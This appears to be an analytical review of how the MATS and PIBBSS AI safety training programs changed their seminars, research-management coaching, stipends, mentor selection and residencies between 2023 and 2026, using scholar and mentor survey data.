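After Summer 2023, MATS changed its seminars, curriculum and coaching, mostly in response to what scholars had said or done. It cut the stipend to save money and used an alumni survey to decide by how much. PIBBSS's changes are harder to trace to fellows' feedback because its reports mostly give the organizers' own reasons.

### Fewer seminars and a new course

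MATS hosted 23 seminars in Summer 2023 and decided afterwards that this was too many. Average attendance was low, and staff didn't think the extra breadth justified the effort. They also suspected that the many seminar announcements had caused scholars to miss more important announcements. At least once, a sizable fraction of scholars didn't know that a deadline was imminent.

MATS planned 12 to 16 seminars for the winter and held 12. Some scholars also invited their own speakers. The winter ratings don't show whether more people came to each talk.

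Some summer scholars had also wanted more time to socialize with their cohort. MATS planned to hold more social events early in the program and near the office, hoping this would make it easier for scholars to organize their own. Winter scholars organized events including music nights, movie nights and a hike, but there are no before-and-after figures on whether scholars got enough social contact.

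The taught material changed twice. Summer scholars had rated Alignment 201 only 6.8/10 on average. Around 25% of scholars attended none of its four discussion sessions, and only about 15% attended all of them. Attendance was poor partly because many mentors had assigned their own reading and some had told scholars to give Alignment 201 a low priority. One scholar found the group's conversations too basic, while another wanted a slower course.

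MATS dropped Alignment 201 for the winter, citing scholars' feedback and a lack of time. Staff also pointed out that the course suited people who, unlike MATS scholars, were studying remotely with little time and little help from a facilitator. In its place, they ran seven weekly discussions of AI safety strategy during the Research Phase and expected scholars to attend unless they opted out.

This wasn't popular either. The median scholar attended four of the seven discussions. Fifty-one percent would have preferred fewer, and another 5.7% many fewer. One scholar did like the random groups, because they led to conversations with people the scholar wouldn't otherwise have met.

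MATS then planned to make the discussion groups opt-in, revise the readings, give the leaders better guidance and hold more of the sessions early. It ran the discussions again in Summer 2024, but over fewer weeks because of the previous cohort's experience.

It is unclear whether scholars learned more from the discussions than from the course. Scholars rated how well they understood the research agendas of major alignment organizations, and their ratings rose by an average of 1.75 points out of 10 in the summer and 1.93 in the winter. The winter increase includes the effect of the discussions, but the summer increase leaves out whatever scholars learned from Alignment 201, because they gave their first rating just after the course. The summer scholars may therefore have learned more in total.

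### From Scholar Support to Research Management

In Summer 2023, five MATS coaches offered Scholar Support. MATS reports that 49 of the 60 scholars used it, for an average of 3.4 hours over the summer. The coaches kept these conversations confidential from mentors. A mentor's opinion affects whether a scholar gets into the extension and sometimes whether they get a grant, so scholars have a reason to hide problems from their mentor.

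Strict confidentiality meant that a coach who knew why a project was stuck couldn't tell the scholar's mentor, the person best placed to help. By the end of the summer, the coaches thought it plausible that this policy "leaves too much value on the table". They planned to follow scholars' research more closely and, if the scholars agreed, summarize it for their mentors.

MATS tried a version of this during the autumn 2023 extension with the scholars of one mentor, Ethan Perez. The program coordinator in London held mandatory weekly meetings with each scholar. These focused on research, whereas Scholar Support had often dealt with things like time management. The coordinator also wrote Perez a weekly report on his scholars' progress and difficulties. A staff member who worked with Perez later mentioned having scholars edit the reports before he received them.

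Working with all of one mentor's scholars made it easier to notice problems they shared. Under the old system, two scholars with the same mentor could have different coaches, neither of whom normally talked to the mentor.

The pilot went better than MATS had expected, and Research Management became the main form of one-on-one staff support that winter. Of the 56 scholars who filled out the final survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once. One staff member thought the new service was more valuable because managers approached every scholar working with a given mentor instead of waiting for scholars to bring them problems.

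Scholars' ratings, however, hardly changed:

| Scholars' answers | Scholar Support, Summer 2023 | Research Management, Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Would recommend it, mean | 7.9/10 | 7.9/10 |
| NPS | +28 | +23 |
| Equivalent grant, median | $750 | $1,000 |
| Equivalent grant, mean | $3,705 | $1,711 |
| Productive hours gained, median | 8 | 10 |
| Productive hours gained, mean | 22 | 21 |

The mean grant value fell by more than half while the median rose. Much of the fall comes from one summer scholar who valued Scholar Support at $40,000. Summer scholars reported gaining 658 productive hours in total, or 22 each, so about 30 people must have answered that question. If the same 30 answered the question about money, the other 29 averaged about $2,450, and the $40,000 answer raised the mean by about $1,250, more than half of the difference between the two programs. If all 49 users answered,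 it raised the mean by only about $760.

The rise in the median doesn't mean much either, because the winter program was two weeks longer. Per week, the median scholar valued Scholar Support at $94 and Research Management at $100, and gained one productive hour from each.

The new service may have been somewhat better than these numbers suggest. Scholar Support was optional, so the people who rated it had chosen to use it. Research managers got the same average rating even though they also met scholars who might never have asked for help.

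The stronger argument for the change is the benefit to mentors. The median mentor valued Research Management at $3,000. Mentors' valuations totaled $88,000, almost as much as the scholars' $95,810, even though there were only about 15 mentors. MATS noted that mentors tend to be better paid than scholars, which probably inflates their valuations. But 57% of mentors said they probably would not have found the time to give scholars the same help themselves. One liked hearing about anything a scholar "doesn't say directly to me, but that I should know".

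That comment also shows a loss for scholars, because someone who is struggling may be less open with a manager who reports to their mentor. MATS still had a Community Manager for personal problems and conflicts, and tried to keep that role separate from evaluation where appropriate. None of the survey questions measured how much scholars held back.

Mentors were less likely than scholars to recommend the service, giving it an average rating of 7.7 and an NPS of +7. Forty percent of those with a research manager suggested that the manager could have more research experience. MATS planned to hire three or four more managers for Summer 2024 and to treat research experience as a key factor in choosing them.

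### A lower stipend for more scholars

MATS cut its stipend from $40 an hour in Summer 2023 to $30 the following winter. Rocket and colleagues describe the cut as "based on alumni feedback", which MATS sought because it was short of money and wanted to know how little people would have accepted.

Thirty-five percent of the alumni surveyed would have taken part without any stipend. The others would have needed an average of $3,486 a month, or about $21.79 an hour. When MATS asked some alumni why their figures were so low, they mentioned savings, jobs they could return to, and the free housing and food. MATS set the stipend at $4,800 a month, which would have been enough for 85% of those surveyed. The money saved paid for about 18 more scholars in a cohort of 63.

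MATS acknowledged that the survey suffered from survivorship bias, because anyone who had found the earlier stipend too low had never joined the program and so wasn't surveyed. Alumni also knew how valuable MATS had been to them, while applicants have to guess. MATS replied that these problems would exist however high the stipend was. That is true, but it also means the survey couldn't show how many good applicants a cut would drive away.

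MATS heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher. Total applications fell from 461 to 429, but the drop could have had many causes, such as the two programs Constellation ran that winter.

The stipend has since gone back up. In Summer 2026 MATS paid $15,000 for 12 weeks, or $31.25 an hour for a 40-hour week. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows in the Winter 2027 program will get $1,600 a week, which is $40 an hour again, before adjusting for inflation.

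### Choosing mentors and protecting their time

Saving money on stipends didn't give mentors more time. In winter 2023–24, 95% of them said taking on another scholar would have slowed their own projects.

MATS responded in part by selecting scholars more carefully. Staff thought some of the summer scholars were unlikely to do research important enough to justify the mentoring they had received, and that better screening would let mentors give the others more attention. For the winter, MATS paid the testing company CodeSignal to check applicants' programming skills. The budget covered tests for only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to review applications by hand to decide who should take one.

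MATS also had mentors describe their working style to applicants. Scholars' average rating of their mentors barely changed, but most of the mentors were new that winter, so it's hard to tell from the ratings whether either measure helped.

The page for MATS's Autumn 2026 program still includes these descriptions. One biosecurity mentor offered two half-hour meetings a week and warned applicants that he would not debug code. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical research group, told applicants that they would probably spend a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about those researchers' work.

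By Winter 2024–25, MATS had far more prospective mentors than it could support. Eighty-seven people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of about 223 scholars, while MATS expected to admit 80. MATS had already planned to introduce an advisory board for these decisions. The selection worked as follows:

1. MATS drew up a list of about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 of them, and got 12. They came from AI companies' safety teams, nonprofits, policy think tanks and grantmakers.
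2. The advisors rated applicants, mostly in their own areas of research, and recommended how many scholars each should get. The median applicant had four reviewers.
3. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of at least 7/10. It also accepted some with ratings between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse.
4. MATS set the number of scholars per mentor using the advisors' ratings and recommendations. For returning mentors, it also used ratings from research managers and former scholars.

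Because of the last step, a mentor could get fewer places if previous scholars had found them unhelpful.

Some LessWrong readers wanted to know who the advisors were. One argued that statistics about the advisors' backgrounds gave outsiders little reason to trust the process. MATS at first defended anonymity as a way to get honest ratings, but later published the names of some advisors.

The new process doesn't seem to have given scholars more of their mentor's attention. The median scholar in Winter 2024–25 was due to share a mentor with two others, compared with one other in Summer 2024. MATS counted co-mentors as a single mentor in these figures.

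Between Summer 2023 and Summer 2025, the number of mentors grew faster than the number of scholars. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) reports 98 scholars and 57 mentors for Summer 2025. That is 1.7 scholars per mentor, compared with four in Summer 2023. Scholars don't necessarily get more than twice as much mentor time, though, because several mentors may now share a project and each may do less.

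MATS also changed which research it supported, though scholars' ratings had little to do with this. It planned to reduce interpretability from 44% of scholars' research in Winter 2023–24 to 35% the following summer because staff thought the subject was overrepresented. They added mentors in AI governance because they thought the field needed more research training. MATS had tried to recruit governance mentors for earlier programs, with little success.

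### What PIBBSS changed

After its first fellowship in 2022, PIBBSS thought the main thing to improve was how much fellows wrote up. The fellows had made good progress, but too little of it reached other researchers during the three months. PIBBSS suspected that academic incentives were part of the reason, since fellows sometimes waited until they had a finished paper when they could have published a forum post sooner.

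This led to the three project reports in 2023, which fellows wrote at the start, middle and end of the fellowship. In them, fellows described their goal, their plan, how the work would reduce AI risk and how it might fail. They also presented their results at a symposium with about 170 visitors. Nora and Dusan were considerably more excited about the research than they had been the year before, and thought the reports had helped. But the 2023 fellows were also more experienced, so the reports probably account for only part of the difference.

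The reason PIBBSS started the residency is less clear. In 2022, fellows could choose to work from an office in Prague, and the group met at two retreats. The 2022 report didn't mention a residency among the planned improvements, yet in 2023 everyone spent six weeks in Prague. Nora and Dusan believed the residency contributed a lot to fellows' research and motivation. One mentor who visited for a week thought a longer stay would have been even better.

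In 2024 PIBBSS extended the residency to the full three months and moved it to the LISA office in London, citing practical advantages and more contact with the AI safety community. It also hired a dedicated program director, and says the response was quite positive.

The same year, PIBBSS cut the closing retreat, previously held just before the symposium, because it couldn't afford it. Feedback convinced the organizers that a clear ending, or "closing the vessel", mattered more than they had realized, and they said they would bring the retreat back if they had the money. For 2025, PIBBSS advertised in-person retreats without saying when they would take place. PIBBSS says the fellowship now under way in Cape Town includes both an opening and a closing retreat. This is the clearest case of PIBBSS acting on feedback, though it took two years and depended on funding.

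A lack of technical help has been a more persistent problem. In 2022, projects about current machine learning systems had the most trouble, and the ones that went well tended to be by fellows who already knew some machine learning. PIBBSS planned to teach more machine learning. By 2024, more projects dealt with current systems, but feedback from fellows and mentors still indicated a need for more technical support with experiments.

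### Both programs in 2026

The current MATS program has the same main elements as in 2023, plus the research managers. The next program runs for 12 weeks, from January 19 to April 10, 2027, in Berkeley and London. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and MATS says research managers meet weekly with most fellows and mentors. The program also includes workshops and seminars. MATS encourages people to attend in person because daily contact with the cohort and other AI safety researchers is "a core part of the program experience".

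Applicants first choose one or more broad research areas. Those who pass this stage apply to particular mentors or groups of mentors, and a matching process uses both sides' rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer. The closing symposium has also changed because there are so many participants. In 2023 scholars gave ten-minute talks, while in Summer 2025 MATS invited ten teams to give talks and held a poster session.

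The extension has changed more. In the winter of 2023–24, admission depended partly on winning a grant from outside MATS. Of the 42 scholars who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, 30 received grants. More scholars named funding as an obstacle to their career at the end of that program than at the start. MATS now arranges the funding itself, including a stipend, housing and computing power, and accepts about 80% of applicants to the extension. MATS hasn't said that the survey led to this change, but the change removes a problem that scholars had reported.

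PIBBSS held its Summer 2026 fellowship in London. PrincInt offered fellows $4,000 a month plus help with housing. Fellows in Cape Town get $3,000 a month, plus accommodation and workday meals. They share an office, where PIBBSS organizes regular talks and community events. They will present their projects at a final symposium.
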